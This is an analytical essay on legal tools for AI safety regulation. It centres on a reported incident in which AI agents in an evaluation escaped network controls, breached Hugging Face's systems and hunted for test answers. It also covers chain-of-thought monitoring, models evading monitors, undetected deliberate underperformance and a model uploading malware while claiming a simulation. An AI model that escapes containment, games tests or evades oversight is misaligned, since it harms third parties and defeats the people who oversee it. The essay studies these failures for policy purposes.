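# Prescriptive rules, performance standards and liability as ways of specifying AI safety

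## What each tool fixes and what it leaves to the firm

Prescriptive rules, performance standards and liability are three legal tools for making a dangerous activity safer. A prescriptive rule requires a firm to use, or not to use, a named method or design feature. A performance standard requires it to reach a stated, measurable result by any method. Liability requires it to pay for harm after it happens, and leaves the choice of precautions to the firm. Regulators in many industries also use a fourth tool, management-based regulation, which requires a firm to study its own risks, write a plan to control them and follow it, but doesn't specify a method or result.

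A legislature has several ways to make car brakes safer. It could require disc brakes on every wheel. It could require every car to stop within a set distance from a set speed, and leave the engineering to the manufacturer. It could make the manufacturer pay whenever a car fails to stop and somebody gets hurt. Or it could make the manufacturer list the ways its brakes might fail, decide what to do about each one and keep records for an inspector. It could also combine these. Legislatures now have the same options for AI, and in particular for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

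Much of the vocabulary comes from *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003). Earlier writers had mostly described regulators as choosing between mandating a technology and mandating an outcome. Coglianese and Lazer added the planning duty, which they had found in food safety, chemical plants and pollution control. Officials in these fields seemed to have developed it independently. The paper's main example is a 1996 rule for American meat and poultry processors. Each processor must find the points in its production line where it can control contamination, choose a limit for each point, and record whether it stays within that limit. Inspectors can read the records and take samples, but the processor picks the limits and the equipment.

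### Where each tool attaches

Coglianese and Lazer sorted their tools by the stage of a firm's work that the law targets: planning, acting or output. For AI, it helps to split output into behaviour and harm, because a system can behave badly without hurting anyone. A developer plans, then applies methods such as a training technique or an isolated test environment. Those methods shape how the system behaves, and that behaviour may or may not cause harm.

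| Tool | Attaches to | Who picks the means | When the duty gets its content | What the authority must know | What it must be able to observe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management-based regulation | The firm's planning | The firm | Partly when the regulator sets criteria for plans, partly when the firm writes its plan | What a good plan contains | Plans, records, and whether staff follow them |
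| Prescriptive rule | The method | The legislature or regulator | When it writes the rule | Which method works, and for which systems | Whether the firm uses the method |
| Performance standard | The system's behaviour | The firm | When the regulator sets the measure and the pass mark | Which behaviour leads to harm, and how much of it to tolerate | The behaviour itself, or a close proxy |
| Liability | The harm | The firm | Under negligence, largely when a court judges the case; under strict liability, mostly beforehand | Afterwards, who caused the harm and (under negligence) what reasonable care required | The harm, and a trail back to the firm |

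The earlier a tool applies in the chain from a firm's methods to its system's behaviour to harm, the more the authority has to assume about the later steps. A prescriptive rule reduces harm only if the prescribed method changes the system's behaviour, and only if that behaviour was causing the harm. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum give the example of a ban on racial variables in AI models. A developer could comply fully and still produce a discriminatory model, because the model can learn much the same pattern from postal codes. The ban could even hinder a developer that wanted to test its model for discrimination.

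A performance standard leaves the method to the firm but requires a measurement. The regulator can sometimes measure a proxy instead of the harm itself, provided the proxy tracks the harm. Coglianese and Lazer mention carbon dioxide, where an official can calculate a plant's emissions from its inputs without putting a detector on the chimney.

Coglianese and Lazer point out that any of their three tools would work if information were free. A government could then write an infinitely detailed technology rule and revise it as soon as a better method appeared. Because information is costly, they compare the tools by how much it costs the government to measure outputs and how similar the regulated firms are, both across the sector and over time. Performance standards are workable when measurement is cheap. Technology mandates are workable when firms are similar and their technology is stable,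 because the regulator can find one good method and expect it to stay good for a while. When neither condition holds, Coglianese and Lazer see a strong theoretical case for planning duties, other things being equal. Coglianese and Crum put general-purpose AI in that position.

The 2003 article barely discusses liability. According to a footnote, liability also aligns a firm's incentives with the public's but is sometimes too weak by itself, especially for problems like pollution. It is attractive for AI because, as Coglianese and Crum (2025) explain in *Regulating Multifunctionality*, a regulator relying on it needn't predict whether damage will come from biased data, a model's architecture, its training or faulty hardware. The cause still has to be found after the damage occurs. A court may have to do this and then decide who is responsible among the developer, the data supplier, the company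 that adapted the model and the user. Under negligence, where a firm pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, the court also has to decide how much care was reasonable. Strict liability, under which the firm pays whether or not it took care, removes only the question of reasonable care.

What a duty requires is separate from how an authority enforces it. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes enforcement before the event from enforcement after it. Before the event, an authority might demand a licence (approval without which the activity is illegal) or a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use). After the event, it might impose fines or order a system off the market. Licensing is a way of enforcing duties, so it doesn't need its own row in the table. A licence can require a firm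 to use a named method, achieve a set result or keep to its own plan.

### Means or ends, precise or open-ended

People tend to describe prescriptive rules as rigid and the alternatives as flexible, and in doing so they run two questions together. One is whether a duty targets means or ends: what the firm does, or what comes of it. The other is whether the duty is precise or open-ended, that is, whether a firm can read off its content in advance or whether somebody settles that content when applying it. (Legal theorists call an open-ended duty a "standard" and a precise one a "rule". That usage invites confusion with performance standards, which are normally precise.)

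Schuett and colleagues use driving to illustrate precision. Under a motorway limit of 70 miles per hour, drivers know beforehand how fast they may go, and a speed camera can check whether they comply. If the duty is instead to "drive at a reasonable speed", each driver has to interpret it, and an official later judges case by case whether they complied.

The two questions together give four combinations. "Use multi-factor login" (which requires a second proof of identity besides a password) is a precise duty about means, and an inspector can check it in minutes. "Use appropriate safeguards" is an open-ended duty about means. The firm chooses the safeguards and finds out whether they were appropriate when a regulator or court looks into them. "Fewer than x failures in y trials" is a precise duty about ends, so the firm knows the pass mark and may use any method to reach it. "Do not create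 unreasonable risk" is an open-ended duty about ends, which gives the firm neither a method nor a pass mark.

Only the login rule leaves the firm no choice of method. The other three are grouped together as "flexible" because they leave it some choice, but they differ a good deal in how sure a firm can be that it complies. A developer with a numerical target can test its system against that target, while one with a duty to use appropriate safeguards can spend heavily and still be judged afterwards to have fallen short. Schuett and colleagues note that specific rules are easier for regulators to enforce but go out of date quickly.

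Writers use these terms inconsistently. Schuett and colleagues call open-ended regulation "principle-based" and record that others have called it "performance-based", "outcome-based", "goal-based" and "management-based". Coglianese and Crum object to calling it "performance-based". When a law makes broad principles binding without any way to measure compliance, they argue, it works much like liability after the fact and very little like a measurable performance standard. Their example is Brazil's AI legislation, which lists general principles and, on one commentator's reading, would allow fines for infringing any of them. Their objection seems right, because a firm facing such a law has no measurable target and learns what a principle requires when an authority applies it to something the firm has already done.

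Precision also varies within each tool. The American workplace-safety rule for plants that handle dangerous chemicals is management-based, since each plant analyses its own hazards and picks its own controls. But parts of the rule are exact, such as the requirements to certify operating procedures every year and arrange a compliance audit every three years. A duty to test AI models can also be more or less precise. "Evaluate the model for dangerous capabilities before release" is more precise than "make the model safe and secure", and a duty to evaluate it by one published protocol is more precise still.

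### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models and datasets. An AI agent is software that uses a model and other tools to carry out tasks with little human direction. At the time, OpenAI was running an evaluation (a test of what a model can do under set conditions) that measured skill at attacking software.

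OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is the company's own account, so it deserves some caution, though much of it is unflattering. It describes how OpenAI's models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised parts of both OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. A research model that OpenAI had no plans to release did most of this. The agents were mainly looking for answers to their test, which had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents that got stuck began to search for solutions on other companies' services.

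Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). California's attorney general has since put the number of agents at about 700 and the length of the intrusion at about two and a half days in his complaint against OpenAI, according to the Vietnamese newspaper SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*. Hugging Face confirmed that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets.

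According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI had not yet noticed the attack, and its security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July. The company made the connection to Hugging Face the next day, announced its involvement on 21 July and published a full technical report on 26 August. Hugging Face's chief executive said he saw no malicious intent by OpenAI.

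Two further admissions in OpenAI's account matter for the choice of legal tool. The company had not applied its public products' safeguards to this evaluation, and the monitors it used elsewhere to read models' written reasoning were not running. An internal team had also seen an agent reach the internet without permission as early as late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp how much the earlier signs mattered.

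### One goal written four ways

Suppose a legislature wants to keep an AI agent under test from reaching outside systems. Each tool turns that goal into a different duty.

A management-based version might read: *before testing an agent's ability to attack software, identify how it could reach outside systems, write down the controls and who may stop a test, follow the plan, and revise it after every incident.* This addresses the missed warnings of May, which look more like a failure of organisation than of technology. But OpenAI already had an incident response plan for AI safety, which it now says it is strengthening. A regulator would have needed a way to tell a good plan from a weak one, and the power to check that staff were using it. Legislatures don't always grant that power. Coglianese and Lazer describe a Massachusetts law that requires firms to write a plan for reducing their use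 of toxic chemicals, but not to carry it out.

A prescriptive rule could be drafted from OpenAI's reforms: *run an automated monitor over the written reasoning of every agent that uses tools in an evaluation, and pause the run if staff cannot show within thirty minutes that a severe alert is false.* OpenAI now requires such monitoring for its more capable models and expects its staff to respond to the most severe alerts in roughly this way. An inspector could check compliance from logs, but it is harder to know whether the method works. OpenAI estimates that its present monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, it also reports using what it learned from its investigation to improve a monitor, so the estimate may overstate how well the method works.

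The precaution a rule requires also depends on when the rule is written. A regulator writing in June 2026 might well have required a different one, such as an isolated test environment that the developer has checked in advance. OpenAI says it had tested and validated its environment, so it could have claimed, with some justification, to be complying with that rule while the agents were escaping.

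A performance standard could require that agents make unauthorised contact with an outside system in fewer than x of y test runs. OpenAI would have been free to meet it through monitoring, isolation, different training or any other method. The regulator would have had to choose x and y and specify exactly what the developer must test. After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during the same kind of task. It found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the software and instructions that surround it in ChatGPT. The same model could therefore pass or fail depending on the software and instructions used in the test.

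The choice of tasks would also matter. During the incident, 93% of the tasks the agents discussed among themselves came from the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. A trial of solvable tasks would probably have produced far fewer failures. Someone also has to notice a failure before it can be counted. According to SGGP, California's complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, and had made 27 of them public. If that is right, a regulator working from published figures would have seen about a third of the failures.

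A liability version is the shortest: *a developer pays for the damage that its agents do to outside systems during a test*. A negligence version would add *if it failed to take reasonable care*. The legislature doesn't have to take a view on monitors or test environments. But liability works only if injured parties can identify the developer, and for five days Hugging Face could not publicly name one. If the intrusion had been smaller, or the developer less willing to come forward, Hugging Face might never have learned who was responsible.

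Liability is also the tool that people have tried to use. On 29 September, a public interest law nonprofit sued OpenAI in a California state court over the attack. It claims that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control without proper safeguards (Law360, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). OpenAI says the suit has no merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). California's attorney general sued on 16 November, alleging a public nuisance (roughly, an interference with the rights of the public) and a breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law. His complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges at least 80 other cyber incidents involving OpenAI's agents (Grande, 2026, *Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing*).

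Neither plaintiff is Hugging Face, and California wants more than compensation for harm. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the state is requesting civil penalties of $2,500 per violation and an order requiring OpenAI to put monitoring systems and secure testing environments in place. Such an order would impose a duty about means. The duty would be more precise if the judge named particular controls than if the judge told OpenAI to adopt adequate ones.

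## How much is known about which AI safety techniques work

The order California wants would help only if somebody knows which monitoring systems and testing environments work. It is partly true that nobody does, and this is an obvious objection to writing safety techniques into law. Researchers have good evidence that several techniques reduce harmful behaviour in today's models. They know much less about how long the benefit lasts, and they can't yet show that a highly capable model has no harmful aims.

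The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review written for governments, lists 17 kinds of technical safeguard, with a benefit and a limitation for each. Filters, for example, are very good at reducing accidental harm, but they need extra computing power and are vulnerable to some attacks. According to the review, policymakers have limited evidence on how well safeguards perform across real uses, and developers differ widely in how much they disclose.

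It is hard to say which AI safety techniques work, partly because a technique can work for one purpose and fail for another. Suppose a safeguard stops 99 out of 100 harmful requests. That is a large benefit if people try once and give up. But someone who makes 100 attempts, each with an independent 1% chance of success, has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

### The main families of technique

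Developers train models to refuse harmful requests mainly by having people rate answers and rewarding the model for giving the kind they rate highly. They also collect jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a refusal, and train the model to resist them. This has made attacks harder. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in September, reports that the model resists jailbreaks much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. OpenAI ran these tests itself. Developers can only train against failures they have examples of, and attackers keep finding new ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026), a statement with more than 100 contributors from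 13 countries, reports that a recent competition produced more than 60,000 successful attacks on 19 AI products.

Filters sit outside the model and block dangerous requests or answers. Some of the best recent evidence for them comes from accidents during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported in 2026 that four of its models had broken into outside systems during such tests, which are normally run without the models' usual filters, as these were. Anthropic later found that the filters on one of its public models would have blocked all three of the incidents it studied closely. However, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a filter doesn't change how the model itself behaves, so it gives no protection once someone gets past it. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, can switch the filter off.

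Removing dangerous material from the training data should stop a model from learning things such as how to make a biological weapon. In a 2025 experiment by O'Brien and colleagues, cited by Casper and colleagues, filtering out text about biological hazards made a model more than ten times as resistant to learning the subject later as techniques applied after the initial training did. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), filtering seems to work better for scientific knowledge than for simpler tendencies such as toxic language. Filtering is also expensive to test, since each experiment may require training a model again.

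Other researchers examine the calculations inside a model, hoping to detect deception that isn't apparent from its answers. Some developers now use these methods alongside ordinary evaluations, but Casper and colleagues think it is unclear whether they add much to simpler methods. Anthropic used them to study its most worrying incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository while writing that it was in a simulation. The analysis "weakly suggested" that the model's statements might not have matched its internal state. That would be weak evidence for a regulator deciding whether to allow a release.

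Isolation, or sandboxing, limits what a model can reach, so it can prevent harm whatever the model is trying to do. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, got around controls that the company had tested. Isolation is therefore sound in principle, but a developer can implement it badly or overestimate its own controls. Isolation also can't protect against an agent whose job requires access to the outside world.

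### How advice on monitoring written reasoning changed

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, in ordinary language before they answer or act. A monitor, often another AI model, can read it for signs of a plan to cheat or cause harm. OpenAI wasn't monitoring its agents' chains of thought when they attacked Hugging Face.

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues called chain-of-thought monitoring "a new and fragile opportunity". The authors came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, and included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) summarises the reasoning behind this description. When a task is hard enough, a model has to write out its steps to solve it, so a monitor can read them. But a developer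 could lose this advantage by changing what it rewards in training, or by adopting an architecture that lets the model do more of its reasoning without words.

Researchers knew that chain-of-thought monitoring wasn't ready to be relied on heavily. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) sets out what developers would have to establish before basing a safety case on it. They would have to show that models would keep reasoning in text that a monitor could read, and find out what dangerous things a model could do without writing any reasoning down.

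In March 2026, OpenAI reported that 13 reasoning models could not reliably control what they wrote in their reasoning, even when told to (Bishop, 2026, *OpenAI Finds AI Reasoning Models Cant Hide Their Thinking*). This is encouraging because a model that can't control its written reasoning will struggle to hide a plan from somebody reading it.

Six months later, OpenAI reported that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without being detected, and could sometimes get sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that the model's system card, a technical document, describes the fall in monitorability as "substantial".

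OpenAI gives some reasons not to overreact. It found no sign that Astra hid messages in innocent-looking text, and Astra was less likely overall than its predecessor to break safety and security restrictions. The evasion findings also come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade. But the system card also records a decline on OpenAI's standard monitorability evaluations. According to a passage quoted in *Astra Is Hard To Monitor*, OpenAI ran tests both with and without an incentive to evade.

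It isn't clear how much of the decline comes from Astra's architecture. The model uses a looped Transformer, which runs its calculations through the same layers more than once. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about the effect on Astra than about other companies copying the design and taking it further, until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

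Even readable reasoning can mislead a monitor. Anthropic ran its new reasoning monitors on the records of its own incidents and found that they would have caught all but the one involving Mythos 5. In that incident, the model had argued that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. A separate set of monitors that can block an action as it happens reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

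OpenAI has extended its monitoring to every outside use of Astra that involves tools, which takes significant computing power. This seems sensible, since an imperfect monitor can still catch a lot. But a rule from the summer of 2025 requiring developers to monitor written reasoning would by now improve safety less than its drafters expected, even if OpenAI complied fully. The technique depends on a property of the model, and developers replace their models every few months.

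### Fixing failures that researchers can measure

The evidence is more encouraging when researchers can say exactly which failure they want to remove. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes an experiment from an Anthropic fellowship programme in which AI agents did the research. The agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to fix ten failures, including deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks.

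Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, train a small model with it for about half an hour, test the model on three to five benchmarks (standardised tests), and try again. Chen and colleagues kept one more benchmark hidden from the agents and rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's general abilities.

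The leading method improved on the original model for all ten failures, including on the hidden benchmark. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one on deception, while human researchers closed 20%. In a separate test on a much more capable model, Claude Sonnet 5 raised the alignment score of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to 65%. The released version scored 72% after Anthropic's full alignment training.

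The comparison with people is weaker than it looks because the 28 human researchers had up to eight hours to develop their ideas and couldn't revise them after seeing results, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points. Their check on general abilities was also fairly loose. The methods passed even though scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by roughly 10 to 12 points in five of them. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 proposed methods for cheating, but none of these became a reported result. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the fixes still work after extensive further training on other tasks.

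Even with these caveats, the study suggests that developers can measurably reduce certain known failures, which is evidence against the claim that nobody knows how to make models safer. It gives less support to a law that requires a specific method, because the agents chose different methods for different failures and surpassed the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average.

The approach also needs a benchmark for each failure, and the most important failures may not have one. Anthropic's pre-release checks gave no warning that its models would misbehave as badly as they did in the four incidents. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the target was real and had no permitted solution. In one that Anthropic built later, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models. That looks like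 real progress, but Anthropic is cautious about it because the new exercise is itself a simulation.

### Where practice is settled and where it isn't

Casper and colleagues conclude that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. Much of that prevention would have been ordinary security work. They also conclude that better methods won't be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them.

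Five practices are fairly settled: access control (giving each person or agent only the permissions it needs), protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft, keeping logs, releasing a model in stages, and reporting serious incidents. Most come from computer security and other older industries, and none requires knowing a model's goals. An inspector can check whether a developer has them in place. OpenAI, for example, encrypts saved copies of Astra and first released the model to selected customers.

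Anthropic's investigation shows the value of keeping logs, because the company could not have searched for incidents without stored transcripts. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The company found a fourth in August while collecting records for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

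Specialists agree that developers should adopt practices such as incident reporting, but they haven't agreed on all the details. Ziosi and colleagues, whose paper leaves out security, class incident reporting as an implementation problem. Companies and governments lack a shared definition of a reportable incident, and only a small fraction of reports lead to any visible response. Ziosi and colleagues find no scientific consensus on other questions, including how to remove a dangerous capability permanently and how to steer a model's behaviour reliably enough to reduce risk.

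The least settled problem is how to show that a capable model has no harmful aims. Good behaviour in an evaluation is weak evidence, because models can often recognise a test (evaluation awareness) and may behave differently during it. Mathematical proofs of safety don't yet scale to large models, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A model's written reasoning and internal calculations offer clues, but they have the weaknesses already described.

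Even a developer with full access to its own models can struggle to explain what they did. On 30 July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because the models had written that they were in a simulation. It then studied the transcripts more closely, re-ran parts of them with altered evidence, questioned the models and examined their internal activity. By September it had concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in a biased way. It searched Mythos 5's training for the origin of that model's biased reasoning and found no single cause. A regulator or court answering the same questions would usually have less access and expertise.

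## Mandates and licence conditions that name a technique

Legislatures have long required particular safety devices. In the Safety Appliance Act of 1893, the US Congress ordered railways to fit their cars with couplers that locked on impact, because workers were losing fingers and sometimes being killed when they joined cars by hand. The Act is a clear example of a prescriptive rule. Congress chose a method that engineers already knew to be safer and described it in terms an inspector could check in a rail yard. Cars had to couple "automatically by impact", and a worker had to be able to uncouple them without going between them. A railway owed a penalty of $100 per violation, even if nobody got hurt. In 1908 the Supreme Court held that a railway couldn't excuse a breach by showing that it had taken reasonable care.

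Inventors had patented automatic couplers about two decades before the Act. But a railway gained little from fitting them until other railways' cars had matching couplers, and meanwhile it paid for equipment its competitors did without. Once the law applied to every railway, complying no longer put any of them at a competitive disadvantage.

### The case for naming a method

AI developers may be in a similar position. If a control that stops a model everywhere at once takes a team of engineers several months to build and test, a developer that does this work gets little in return until something goes wrong, while a rival that skips it can release sooner. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, disagrees, predicting in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026) that developers who can shut down their agents will "ship faster" and win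 customers. If he is right, a mandate would burden developers very little, but the need for one would be harder to explain.

A rule that names a method is also easy to enforce and to follow. An inspector can check in a day or two whether a developer keeps logs, but checking whether its model would deceive users could take months.

Supporters of such rules also want them to apply before anyone gets hurt. *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (Rep. Pramila Jayapal's office, 2026) argues that AI harms can spread too fast for later enforcement to stop them, and that fines don't repair the damage and do little to deter the next offence. Her office would also rather spell out companies' obligations than leave judges to work them out case by case.

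The argument I find most persuasive concerns careless firms.

If a rule requires a shutdown control, a firm can't dispute for long whether it has one. By contrast, a firm that must write its own safety plan can write a thin one, and a firm that expects never to be sued can ignore liability.

All these advantages depend on the legislature having picked a method that works. With couplers, Congress could safely assume that it had. For AI, access control and logging come close to that standard, but monitoring a model's written reasoning already looks less reliable than it did in 2025. (A method can also stay in the law after better ones appear, a problem known as lock-in.)

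### From a named function to a named technique

Drafters can reduce this risk by naming a function instead of a technique. For example, a law could require equipment to be able to stop a model without specifying how. The 1893 Act was somewhere in between, since it required a particular kind of coupler but let railways choose the design.

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, mostly specified a function rather than a technique. Alongside a general duty of reasonable care, it would have required a developer to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before starting to train a covered model. That meant stopping the training and every version of the model that the developer controlled. The bill left the engineering to the developer. It sensibly excluded copies that other people were running on their own computers, because the developer couldn't switch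 those off.

This duty still prescribed a means. The bill's word "promptly" is much less precise than a performance standard for the switch would be, such as a requirement that a developer stop its model within ten minutes in 99 of 100 drills.

Newsom objected mainly to the bill's coverage. The bill applied to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, at a cost of more than $100 million, and he argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. A rule that prescribes a good method can therefore still fail to cover the systems that need it.

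The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, also uses a figure of $100 million in computing costs. It describes the required function in more detail than SB 1047 did. A covered company would have to be able to stop a system from producing output, end users' access to it, suspend an account or pattern of use, and shut it down. The Department of Homeland Security would have to issue rules to this effect within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. It would also have to consider graduated measures, such as slowing a system down, disabling one of its capabilities or switching its users to an earlier version.

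The bill does not specify a technique. It requires the department to publish voluntary standards for shutting a system down, but gives it 180 days to do so. The binding rules could therefore come three months before the standards.

The Stop Rogue AI Act covers more functions. The federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would write standards for inventorying AI agents, verifying who built and operates them, monitoring them in real time, and revoking their access (*Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents*, Rep. Josh Gottheimer's office, 2026). According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the standards would include several levels of security measures, known as "defense in depth".

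Defence in depth is a design principle whose layers an inspector can count, but the number of layers is a poor guide to safety. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of attacks. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% of attacks get past both, but if they miss the same attacks, 10% still do. A firm with either pair of monitors could comply with a rule requiring two layers.

NIST would also have to decide how specific to be about identity. Infoblox, one of the bill's supporters, praises it for promoting standards built on existing infrastructure such as the domain name system, which translates web addresses into the numbers computers use. Infoblox sells products for managing that system, and GoDaddy, another supporter, sells domain names, so both have a commercial reason to want the government to adopt this approach. It may well be a good one, and Infoblox points out that open standards would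 keep agencies from depending on one supplier.

The EU AI Act comes closer to naming a technique. Article 50 requires companies whose systems generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a "machine-readable format", so that software can detect that it is artificial. The marking methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Article 50 took effect in August 2026, at least for newly released systems. Nair (2026) noted five weeks later that no enforcement action had targeted the behaviour of AI agents, though a duty to mark content was unlikely to lead to much enforcement of that kind.

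An inspector can easily check whether a generated image carries a mark, but it is harder to judge whether the mark is robust. Metadata (information attached to a file) usually disappears when someone takes a screenshot, and a watermark hidden in the wording of a text can weaken when someone paraphrases the text. The phrase "technically feasible" lets the duty adapt to these limits, but it also leaves part of an apparently precise rule open-ended.

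A voluntary code of practice supplies more of the detail, and its first draft comes closest of all these texts to naming techniques. The draft, which the European Commission published in December 2025, called for companies to combine several marking techniques, including metadata and an imperceptible watermark, because no single one was sufficient.

It is also one of the least binding, because a company can decline to sign the code and show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The Stop Rogue AI Act's standards would likewise be guidance for most organisations, although federal agencies and contractors would have to build the safeguards into how they buy and deploy agents. The heavy fines are for breaching the broader duties to be able to stop a system or to mark its output. This division seems reasonable when techniques are changing quickly, but it gives up some of the clarity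 that made prescriptive rules attractive.

### Would the AI Kill Switch Act have covered the Hugging Face incident?

Lieu's office claims that the Act addresses the problems caused by OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) gives two reasons to doubt this. A covered incident has to happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", but the breach began inside a test. The Act also covers only systems that a company offers to third parties, and OpenAI had not released the model involved.

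The bill's text makes the second problem look smaller. It applies the third-party test to the company, which must offer a covered system to others and, with its affiliates, have earned at least $500 million from such technology in the previous calendar year. Whether a system is covered depends only on its computing cost. A company that qualifies because of its public products might therefore have to keep a shutdown capability for its unreleased models too. PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* also reports that the breach involved both GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable pre-release model.

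However, the bill requires the $500 million to come from "such technology", and it isn't entirely clear what that covers. If it means one particular model, a new model can't count, because it earned nothing the year before. A regulator would probably prefer a broader reading, and the bill would let the department update both definitions by rule.

The testing exclusion is more serious. The 15-day reporting duty and the government's power to order a shutdown both depend on a covered incident. Losing control of a system counts, as does a system hiding its actions from a monitor, but only outside testing. The government could argue that the exclusion no longer applied once OpenAI's agents had escaped, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in "a controlled environment". OpenAI could reply that it was still running "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. OpenAI's reading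 seems closer to the bill's wording. If it is right, the company would have had no duty to report the breach under the Act, and the department could not have used its emergency power.

Timing may explain this. The version of the bill that Lieu posted has a drafting stamp of 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack and eight days before OpenAI admitted its involvement.

Even without the exclusion, the Act would probably not have stopped this breach. OpenAI's account contains no sign that the company tried to shut the agents down and failed. The company hadn't noticed what the agents were doing, and a shutdown control is useful only to someone who knows there is something to shut down. A monitoring requirement would have addressed the problem more directly.

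Lieu's office cites a second case, in which the Commerce Department used an export law to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models because of their hacking abilities. The Act doesn't seem to cover this case either, because its emergency power applies only after the department determines that a covered incident "has occurred", and the list of incidents doesn't include a dangerous ability.

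A rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the Secretary of Commerce restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use if the model "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring. The Secretary could then act on an unreleased model before it did any damage, but would have to predict a catastrophe, which is much harder than confirming that an incident has happened.

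Under the Kill Switch Act, a company that lacked the required capability could owe up to $2 million a day even if nothing had gone wrong, and one that defied an emergency order could owe $20 million a day. At the lower rate, a company with just $500 million in annual covered revenue could owe that entire amount after 250 days. The bill excuses minor violations and technical defects that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering them.

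The bill doesn't require companies to practise shutting their systems down, though the department could add drills through its rules. Without drills, a company might discover only during an emergency that its shutdown control doesn't work. The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast, and Lieu wanted a vote before the current Congress ends in January.

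### Licences and the burden of proof

An authority that licenses AI companies can require specific methods as a condition of the licence, as a prescriptive rule would. It can also leave the methods open and make the applicant prove that its system is safe enough. The applicant then has to wait if nobody knows whether its system is safe.

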